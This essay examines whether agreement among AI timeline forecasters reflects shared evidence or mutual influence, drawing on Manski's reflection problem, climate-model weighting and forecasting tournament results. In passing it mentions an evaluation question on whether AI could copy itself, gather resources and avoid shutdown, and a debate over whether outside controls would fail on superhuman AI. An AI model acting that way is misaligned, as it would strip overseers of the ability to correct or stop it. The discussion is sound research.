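Forecasters may be closely tied even when their methods are separate. Sarma and colleagues rely on this distinction when they treat the shift toward earlier dates in surveys, markets and computing-based models as agreement between "independent methods". They rate the shift as highly robust, by which they mean consistent and independent. But in the same report they warn that forecasters and AI companies "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors".

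| | Expert surveys | Prediction sites and markets | Models based on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Surveys of AI researchers | Metaculus | Davidson's model |
| Change in the median date | 2060 to 2047 | About 2070 to about 2033 | 2040 to about 2030 |
| Period | 2022 to 2023 | 2020 to early 2026 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Role of new AI systems | They shape researchers' impressions | Forecasts often move soon after a release | They supply data on algorithms |
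| Role of human judgment | Supplies the whole answer | Supplies the whole answer | Fills in what nobody can measure |

The forecasts from the three methods moved at different times and were about different things. Metaculus has to define AGI narrowly enough to settle the question, which Sarma and colleagues think makes its dates earlier. So the forecasts in the table agree less than "timelines have shortened" suggests.

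The methods also rely on evidence from the same few companies' products. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, in the middle of the period when the Metaculus date moved earlier. The models use measurements of computing power and algorithms instead of impressions, but those measurements come from the same companies' systems. Epoch AI collects much of the data, and its figures appear in the RAND report, CFG's background research and the AI Futures Project's estimates of company revenue. An error in Epoch's data would spread widely even if forecasters did not defer to one another.

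If each shift alone would double the odds of AGI by 2035, three independent shifts should raise a 20 percent estimate to 67 percent. If all three shifts are reactions to the same news, they should raise it only to 33 percent.

The right answer is probably in between, because each method protects against some mistakes in the others. A badly worded survey question doesn't change the number of chips in a data center, and a bad estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't affect most of the researchers who answer surveys. Many of those researchers have little to do with the people in the table of ties above. But using several methods doesn't protect against a mistake common to all of them, such as reading too much into impressive new models.

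Sarma and colleagues also cite what they call an independent European assessment, which concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND itself published that assessment. Its authors include Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, who both worked on CFG's scenarios. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that it reviewed the same evidence. The assessment therefore adds little as separate confirmation, though it may be a careful report.

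### A closed circle or an open argument

Critics see this as a small group of people who cite, review and hire one another. A commenter on Clarke's post complained of "anti-deference", in which a community dismisses experts who contradict it, such as Marcus or the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ignores whole fields, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Another pointed out that people who argue for short timelines may not know or mention the best objections. A group like this could grow more confident without learning anything new.

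Sarma and colleagues share some of these concerns. They found few independent modelers and no systematic attempt by outsiders to reproduce Cotra's or Davidson's results. They want economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join in, and they think well-organized disagreement is worth more than consensus.

Defenders can reply that these forecasters explain themselves unusually well. Anyone can put their own numbers into the AI Futures Model on a public website. When the team released it, they disclosed a bug and mistaken assumptions in the model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. Marcus, whom the community had supposedly dismissed in 2022, was one of the reviewers.

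The offer is limited because the team decides which criticisms to pay for, and the largest prize is for writing a scenario, a forecasting method that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken would have to try for the smaller prize.

The best evidence for the defenders is that forecasters who know each other keep disagreeing. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032, even though they had built the model together and talked constantly. Over the next three months, Kokotajlo moved to mid-2028 and Lifland moved earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project. If either had been copying the other, the gap should have closed. But they could have made similar changes because they saw the same news or because they discussed it with each other, and their published medians would look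 the same either way.

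## Methods for telling shared evidence from influence

When two AI forecasters who know each other keep moving their predicted dates in the same direction at the same time, they may be reacting to the same news or to each other. The correlation between their forecasts can't show which, even across hundreds of forecasts.

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the year in which AI will take over AI research, and each makes a private error with a variance of 1. They ignore each other but rely on the same benchmark, which adds a common error that also has a variance of 1. Each person's total error then has a variance of 2, and the two total errors have a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 0.5.

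In the second case, they have no evidence in common but listen to each other. Each takes a weighted average of the two original forecasts and gives the other person's forecast β times as much weight as their own. Each total error then has a variance of (1 + β²) / (1 + β)², the covariance is 2β / (1 + β)², and

correlation = 2β / (1 + β²)

If β is about 0.27, the correlation is again 0.5, and Ana's final forecast is about 79 percent her own view and 21 percent Ben's. Both causes can also operate at once. For example, if the benchmark's error had a variance of 0.5, a β of only 0.10 would produce the same correlation.

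The errors are larger in the first case, but someone can use that to tell the cases apart only if they already know how large the private errors are. If the private errors in the second case had a variance of 3 instead of 1, the variances and covariance would be exactly the same as in the first case.

The cause of the agreement matters to anyone who wants to average the two forecasts. In both cases, each private error has a variance of 1. If Ana and Ben only listened to each other, they moved toward each other by the same amount, so their average didn't change and its error has a variance of 0.5. If they shared the benchmark, the variance is 1.5. Influence does less harm here, though it would do more harm if Ben copied Ana.

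### The reflection problem

Economists know a general version of this difficulty as the reflection problem. The name comes from Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1993. In its simplest model, applied here to forecasters,

forecast = β × the group's average forecast + the effect of the person's own evidence

Suppose everyone in a group has the same evidence and expects AGI six years earlier than other people do. The evidence could justify all six years, with nobody following the group (β is 0), or it could justify only three, with the other three coming from half the group's six-year difference (β is 0.5). Both explanations fit the forecasts perfectly, and adding members with the same evidence wouldn't help tell them apart. Manski showed that researchers can't estimate β in this model if everyone in a group has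 the same evidence, or if the average evidence is the same in every group. They also need to know in advance who is in each person's group, because they can't work that out from behavior alone.

In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared this problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

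Friendship also makes influence hard to identify, because people choose friends who are like them. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a parent's question: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because he follows Joey's example, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing under both of them. Similarly, a startling new model could shift AI forecasters' views in the same direction without any of them influencing the others.

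Shalizi and Thomas proved that hidden similarity can look exactly like influence. If Ian and Joey are friends, and Joey's past behavior reveals a taste for risk, their friendship suggests that Ian shares that taste, which predicts what Ian will do next. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if neither affects the other. Similarly, people inclined to expect fast change may join the same organizations and keep reacting alike to events. Researchers could try to measure every trait that brings friends together, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that this generally takes unusual control over data collection and a lot of money.

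Manski concluded that behavior alone is too weak as evidence, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons. Six tests for AI forecasts draw on these kinds of evidence.

| Test | If the forecasters share evidence | If one influences another |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of revisions | Forecasts move soon after news, whoever the forecasters know | One person moves and that person's followers move later, even without news |
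| Copied details | They agree on what the evidence settles and differ on arbitrary choices | They also share mistakes and arbitrary numbers |
| Private forecasts before discussion | They agree before they talk | They agree only afterward |
| Outsiders | Outsiders with the same evidence agree just as much | Insiders agree more with one another than with outsiders |
| Errors after accounting for known inputs | The correlation disappears | Some correlation remains |
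| Removing a source | Each forecast changes without the evidence but not without the colleague | The forecast changes without the colleague |

### Timing and copied details

The order in which forecasters change their minds can be a very misleading sign of influence. A forecaster who follows AI full time may revise within days of a new model's release, while a professor with other duties may respond to the same release months later. The professor will look like a follower even if the two have never heard of each other.

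A more refined version uses one-sided ties. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, whereas shared surroundings should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on a simulated network of 400 people who had no influence on one another. A hidden trait affected both whom they befriended and how fast their behavior changed. In about 77 percent of 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that researchers had taken as a sign of influence.

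Timing also helps only if researchers know how long influence takes. Manski noted that some studies assume people copy their contemporaries, that others assume a delay of a few years or a generation, and that they rarely give evidence for the choice. Spiro allowed about three months for forecasters to start using ChatGPT, so the study would have missed any influence that took a year. Influence can also come before publication. Anyone comparing only release dates would conclude that *AI 2027* came too late to affect most of the European scenarios, but one of their authors had reviewed it. The forecast revisions of November 2026 are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

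Matching details are often better evidence of copying, because independent forecasters would have little reason to agree on them. *AI 2027* and the European "Arms Race" scenario both limit knowledge of a secret project to 200 people. Suppose that, before seeing this match, a reader puts the chance of copying at 20 percent, and that copying would certainly reproduce the number. If an independent team would pick 200 one time in ten, because it is a round number, the match raises the chance of copying to 71 percent. For a less obvious number that an independent team would pick one time in fifty, the chance would rise to 93 percent.

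Matching arbitrary settings in two models are also evidence of influence. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* assumed, in its faster version, that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10 percent less time than the last. The data didn't determine that figure, so if another team's model also used 10 percent, that team probably took the number from the first model, or both teams took it from somewhere else.

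Anyone who searches two scenarios for shared details, however, will find some that match by chance. If each scenario contains 500 details and each detail has a 1 percent chance of matching, about five will match. A copied detail also doesn't show that the forecast's conclusions were copied. The European authors could have borrowed the number 200 and still decided for themselves whether an arms race was plausible. And the test misses anyone who copies a forecast but invents new details.

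### Private forecasts and outsiders

Some forecasting tournaments collect forecasts before people talk. Doing this with Ana and Ben would distinguish shared evidence from influence, because their private forecasts would already have a correlation of 0.5 if they shared a benchmark, and no correlation if they only influenced each other. But real forecasters may have read one another for years before anyone asks for their private views, so earlier influence can look like independent agreement.

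The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a discussion passes on facts as well as opinions. A better experiment would give one group new facts and a second group the same facts plus a famous forecaster's date. If the first group moved its median two years earlier and the second moved its median three years earlier, the extra year would come from the forecaster's date. The extra year wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since the forecaster may know something that isn't in the facts provided.

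Shalizi and Thomas describe a way to estimate influence between two people without an experiment. Researchers find a third person who resembles the first as much as the second does, but who can't have influenced the first. Any similarity between the first and third must have another cause, so only the extra similarity between the first and second counts as influence. If two colleagues' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with a comparable stranger's, influence might explain the remaining 0.2.

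It is hard to find outsiders who are otherwise comparable to the scenario writers. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey are useful for testing the effect of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* because they responded before either was published. They found the argument for a research feedback loop plausible, but were less confident of a fast takeoff than the scenario writers. That gap could come from influence among the scenario writers, but those writers may also have thought about the question for longer, or have started writing scenarios because they already expected a fast takeoff.

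Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a method that needs no matched strangers. Researchers would repeatedly split a whole network in half at random and check whether one half's past views help predict the other half's later views. They warn that this may often fail to detect real influence. There are also only a few dozen prominent AI forecasters to split.

### Accounting for inputs and removing a source

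If researchers knew the error in Ana and Ben's benchmark, they could subtract it from both forecasts. The remaining errors would be unrelated if the benchmark was all the two had in common. But if the researchers could account for only half of the variance that the benchmark added, the remaining correlation would be 0.33. Anyone who attributed that to influence would conclude that Ana and Ben each gave the other's view a β of about 0.17, when they had ignored each other.

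Even studies with excellent data have this problem. Shalizi and Thomas discuss one that traced how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger and accounted for 46 personal and network characteristics. If a trait missing from those 46 affected both friendship and interest in the service, its effect would still look like influence. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook real influence. If Ben uses a benchmark because Ana recommended it, treating the benchmark as a neutral input hides her influence on him.

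We should expect even independent forecasters to have correlated errors. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) cites two teams that put the expected error correlation between independent climate models at 0.5 rather than 0. The real climate followed only one of the many paths that chance allowed, and even a perfect model couldn't predict which. When researchers subtract the observed climate from two models' outputs, the same chance variation enters both errors, just as the benchmark does for Ana and Ben. The year AGI arrives will also depend partly on chance. If a war delayed it by five years, nearly all forecasters would be wrong in the same direction without having copied anyone.

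Nobody can calculate the errors in takeoff forecasts yet, so researchers would have to compare the forecasts instead, after accounting for each author's data and definitions.

The last test is to find out what a forecaster would believe without a given source. Anyone can do this directly with a computer model such as the AI Futures Model, by changing an input and seeing how far the date moves. Researchers have to ask human forecasters. The answers can be informative, and few other kinds of evidence could have shown that the people around Lifland had moved his timeline. Economists long refused to use such answers as data, as Manski complained in the 2006 lecture.

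Forecasters asked why they changed their minds may not know, or may prefer to say that they think for themselves. Some changes also have more than one cause. Kokotajlo's February 2025 revision seems to have needed both an argument from colleagues and events that made it persuasive. If so, removing either would undo the whole change, and adding the two effects together would count it twice.

A retraction comes close to an experiment. When the AI Futures Project disclosed a bug and mistaken assumptions in the model behind *AI 2027*, people who had relied on the model had a reason to change their forecast dates, unlike those who had separate grounds for the same dates. Comparing the two groups would have shown how much the model influenced forecasts, provided that nothing else important happened in the same weeks.

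### How climate scientists trace related models

Climate scientists have long dealt with forecasts that are related to one another. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), institutions run the same experiments on their own models, and researchers often average the results, giving each model equal weight. But teams frequently start a new model by copying an old one, changing parts of it and renaming it. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) point out in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that users may take the new name as a sign of independence.

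One way to identify related models is to compare their output. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by their patterns of temperature or rainfall. This grouped together many models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. A 2013 follow-up with the same main title found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and argued that this had largely gone unnoticed.

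Two good climate models should both resemble the real climate, so similar results don't prove common descent. Kuma and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built hydrological models from known parts but couldn't recover the whole family tree from the results alone. Kuma and colleagues therefore traced the descent of 167 climate models through papers and technical documents, since few teams publish their code.

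The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), in a summary of the finished study, reports that the three largest families supplied about 70 percent of the climate models in the latest generation, up from 52 percent in the previous one. Kuma's team then tried giving related models less weight. One scheme gives each original model the same weight and divides that weight equally at each split. If a model splits into two branches and one of those splits again, the undivided branch gets half of the weight and the two newest models get a quarter each.

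This lowered the average climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide) of the latest generation of climate models by about 0.25°C, but made almost no difference to the previous generation's average. Part of the apparent increase in sensitivity between generations came from the latest one including more models from families that predict strong warming.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, use distances instead of family trees:

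weight = exp(−D² / σ_D²) ÷ [1 + the sum of exp(−S² / σ_S²) over all other models]

D is the model's distance from observations, and S is its distance from each other model. The two σ values set what counts as a large distance. The numerator is larger for more accurate models, and the denominator grows with the number of near-copies. If two of three equally accurate models are identical and the third is very different, the identical models get 25 percent of the weight each and the third gets 50. Adding another copy leaves the different model at 50 percent and splits the other half among the three identical ones. Knutti and colleagues concede that the formula may unfairly penalize independent models that have become similar because they are all approaching the truth.

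Abramowitz and colleagues recommend a simpler rule for general use: take one model from each institution, remove near-copies submitted by different institutions, and allow a second model from the same institution if it is clearly different. They don't treat shared, well-tested physics, such as the equations for air flow, as a reason to trust the models' agreement less. A shared but uncertain guess about clouds is a much better reason for doubt.

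### What carries over to AI outlooks

Grouping by descent carries over well from climate models to AI forecasts. *AI 2027*, its takeoff supplement and the later AI Futures Model all come from one team, and Davidson's takeoff model and GATE belong in the same family as Cotra's report. Suppose three outlooks from one family give a fast takeoff 60, 60 and 50 percent, and two unrelated ones give it 20 and 10. The plain average is 40 percent, but it falls to 29 percent if each family counts once. More publications from the first family would raise the plain average even if nobody had changed their mind, much as the growth of a few model families raised average climate sensitivity.

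Forecasts have to be grouped separately for each claim. Abramowitz and colleagues stress that two climate models can be closely related for one purpose and not for another. Similarly, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team may belong together on the importance of computing power but not on how much of it China can build. On biological weapons, forecasts that use the same virology test belong together even if the forecasters have never met. Agreement about how many chips Nvidia sold is like climate models' agreement about the flow of air, which is well understood, whereas a shared guess about how quickly ideas get harder to find is more like a shared guess about clouds, which are less well understood.

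Related models can still disagree, so they don't necessarily count as one. The two largest climate families, with 17 and 14 models in the latest generation, cover a wide range of climate sensitivities, partly because teams adjust the same components differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise got different dates from one model. Kuma and colleagues add that a team may have copied a model because it was the best available, and giving the copies less weight would then discard a useful judgment. Coady defends followers who choose their experts well on the same grounds.

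The formula by Knutti and colleagues is much harder to apply to AI forecasts. Climate scientists can test a weighting scheme on past decades and discard it if it makes predictions worse. AI forecasters have no past takeoffs to test against, and they can't change one part of an essay and rerun the rest as they could with code. Any precise weights for AI outlooks would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chose them.

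### A procedure for readers

A reader who finds several outlooks in agreement can get most of the benefit of these methods without a formula for the weights.

1. Write the claim as one sentence with a date and a definition. Set aside any outlook that includes the event in a story without saying how likely it is.
2. For each remaining outlook, list the data, models and people behind its view of that claim. Acknowledgments and appendices usually name most of them.
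3. Group the outlooks that depend on the same things. Copied details and comments on drafts may reveal connections that the authors don't mention.
4. Look up what each author predicted before joining the group, and find a competent outsider who has considered the same claim.
5. Ask how much of each group's case would survive if its main source turned out to be wrong.
6. Work out the probability twice, first as if all the groups had a single piece of evidence between them and then as if each group had its own.

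The last step follows Manski's advice to begin with the range that weak assumptions allow and narrow it only with assumptions one can defend. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 percent probability, then finds five outlooks that support it, three in one group and two in another, and each group's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Counting the outlooks as five separate pieces of evidence, each with that ratio, would raise the probability to 98 percent. Counting by group gives 69 percent if the two groups are independent and 43 percent if they rely on the same evidence. If the reader would make the same decision at 43 percent as at 69, they don't need to find out how closely the groups are connected.

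## What private forecasts, structured debates and resolved questions show

If argument makes forecasters agree, people who argue for months should end up closer together than they began. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons worked through 172 questions about threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. Before giving their final answers, they read another team's arguments.

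The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a prediction about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so on the long-range questions participants also tried to predict one another's answers. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead the two groups to agree on good estimates.

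That didn't happen. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Final median for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

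After four months, the AI experts still thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The organizers published the results in a journal in 2025 and concluded that neither side had persuaded the other much. They suspected that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

Perhaps the participants had too many questions to go deeply into any of them. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a follow-up on AI alone in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were worried about AI. People in the effective altruism community or at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended most of the worried group. The participants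 read background material, wrote to one another and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The worried group's estimate therefore fell from 250 times the skeptics' to about 170 times. Many participants said even these changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Since the institute had picked people for their extreme estimates, some drift toward the middle would have been likely without discussion.

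The two groups agreed on a good deal. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the worried group. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 percent chance. So they disagreed mainly about how soon powerful AI would lead to disaster. Hardly anything that could happen by 2030 would settle that disagreement. One of the best test questions they found was whether outside evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

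### Strangers and friends

Both projects suggest that people with settled views on AI risk rarely give them up because of what the other side thinks. It is therefore unlikely that the outlooks agree because a good scenario persuaded skeptics.

AI forecasters may usually influence one another through long relationships with friends and colleagues, though, and the tournament didn't reproduce those. It brought strangers together for a few months and offered them nothing for agreeing. Among friends and colleagues, the conversation goes on for years, and the person with the short timeline may also review your draft or decide whether to hire you. Many people join such a group before they have a view. The follow-up excluded them by design, since it recruited only people who already had strong opinions. Lifland moved his timeline earlier after spending time with people who had shorter ones, not after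 losing a debate.

People who start close together may also find it easier to move. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 can switch to 2032 because a friend thinks so, without changing much else, whereas raising a probability from 0.1 percent to 25 percent means accepting a different picture of the world. The tournament is good evidence that argument rarely moves people between camps, but poor evidence about how they joined a camp or how similar their views become once they are in it.

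### The joint essay by rival authors

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams also argued face to face, but unlike the tournament's participants, they wrote to find common ground. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended the July 2025 workshop with Thomas Larsen from the first team and Sayash Kapoor from the second. Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations there and elsewhere, and the rest of the group rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. Asterisk published it that November.

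Besides agreeing that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, they agreed on what the world would look like until then. AI would work mostly as a tool and could not operate by itself for long. Automating one part of AI research would speed up the research overall, but not dramatically, because other parts would still be slow. In early 2029, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed on policies, including outside audits, whistleblower protection and not giving AI control of critical systems. All of them thought an intelligence explosion hidden from the public inside a company would be dangerous.

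They still disagree about what follows. Kokotajlo's team thinks AI's odd failures will probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can manage AI largely through controls outside the model, but Kokotajlo's team thinks such controls will fail once AI is much more capable than people, so the AI itself must have the right goals. They also haven't resolved their older dispute over the research feedback loop.

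One of the essay's predictions is holding up well. Both teams thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Agreement between rivals should be stronger evidence than agreement between friends, and Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement was the more informative here because it went against their leaning.

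The prediction about science has done badly. Todd also reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The teams could answer that mathematics isn't all of science, or that people chose the problems. But hardly anyone reading the essay in 2025 would have expected these results by the following autumn, let alone in a world where AI couldn't make discoveries. The two teams shared this mistake because both based their expectations for 2026 on the models of 2025, and their disagreement about the 2030s didn't correct those expectations.

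Other claims are still undecided. Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, finds no large effect on employment or economic growth yet, which fits the essay. The essay's sentence about booking flights can hardly be proved wrong, since it would be true even if AI booked every flight correctly. METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is also hard to compare with the essay, because the essay expected no dramatic acceleration but gave no number.

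### What the tournament's participants got wrong

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts, which participants had finished a month before ChatGPT came out. These are the probabilities participants had given to the results AI actually achieved on four tests.

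| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems scored enough points for a gold medal at the olympiad, a contest for high-school students that machines can't enter. The superforecasters had given this about a one-in-43 chance.

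The experts clearly did better on AI, but how much better depends on how many separate surprises there were. If the four results were unrelated, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the outcome about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four results came from the same few companies improving the same kind of model, so they were closer to one surprise. The experts' average probability was 24.6 percent and the superforecasters' was 9.7 percent, a ratio of only 2.5. That is a fairly weak reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI.

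Both groups underestimated AI progress, though they disagreed about what AI would do to humanity by 2100. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Shared enthusiasm for technology can't explain mistakes in both directions. Perhaps both groups relied too much on what was publicly known in 2022, which made language models look weak and carbon capture look promising.

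Their errors differed, however. Across all the resolved questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which would not have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes.

Across the full set of questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which favors such a rule. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the results so far can't settle the argument about extinction. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.

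### A survey of people who expect AGI soon

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 who answered were very different from the superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 brain-based forecast, ranked third among the respondents.

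| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
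| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a much better record on benchmarks than the tournament's, though over one year instead of three. The Metaculus median of 1.21 for RE-Bench, which the Centre for Future Generations put in its takeoff scenario, was a little too high. (The official result came from a single model tested on five of the seven tasks, so the true best score may have been higher.)

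Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark scores therefore gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's timeline. Some people expect human-level machines later because they doubt that high scores bring AI close to doing real jobs, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly this position.

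Respondents' biggest miss was on revenue, which they underestimated, and this counts against the view that they simply believe the hype. Some of the error arose because the survey quoted an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, but only as a precaution, so respondents may have misjudged the company's caution as much as its models' capabilities. Epoch AI therefore goes too far in concluding that they underestimated how much AI could help amateurs.

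### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. For each numerical prediction, the team measured how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October, about three times as long. Progress averaged about 65 percent of the scenario's pace across the different kinds of prediction.

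The scenario's largest error was on SWE-bench Verified. It had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. AI Digest's readers had also overestimated this benchmark. The two forecasts came from overlapping circles, and some respondents said companies were training their models to do well on this test, a reason that would have appealed to both groups. The team did better than the readers on revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

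The grade depends a good deal on the choice of method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. The team gave itself good marks for describing AI agents as impressive but unreliable, and admitted that some other passages were already true when it wrote them. It had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at no more than two months.

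A good grade for 2025 is also weak evidence for *AI 2027* over its rivals. The scenario departs from Narayanan and Kapoor's view only when AI takes over AI research, which doesn't happen until 2027. The joint essay shows that both teams expected much the same before then. The grade does bear on timing. In April 2026, AI Futures Project listed it among the reasons for moving its dates earlier, since progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace would bring full automation of coding in 2028. By October, Todd estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

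The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated the speed of AI progress and *AI 2027* overestimated it, so averaging two such forecasts would help much more than averaging two from the same camp. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has very few resolved forecasts to learn from, and one scenario's first year adds only a handful.

### Experts asked separately

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists answer separately instead of arguing in teams. The institute plans to continue for three years, which will show who changes their mind and when.

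The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), measures how much of the uncertainty lies between experts and how much within each one:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Disagreement between the experts supplied about half of the panel's total variance. For example, if each expert's forecast for an event has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the standard deviation for the whole panel is about 14 years. A single expert's range would then be about 30 percent too narrow to represent the panel. The detailed outlooks agree with one another far more than these experts do, so their agreement is not typical of people who study AI.

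The panel's dates are also later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI that can outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the work in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they did agree by then, the median expert's median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a date of 2047.

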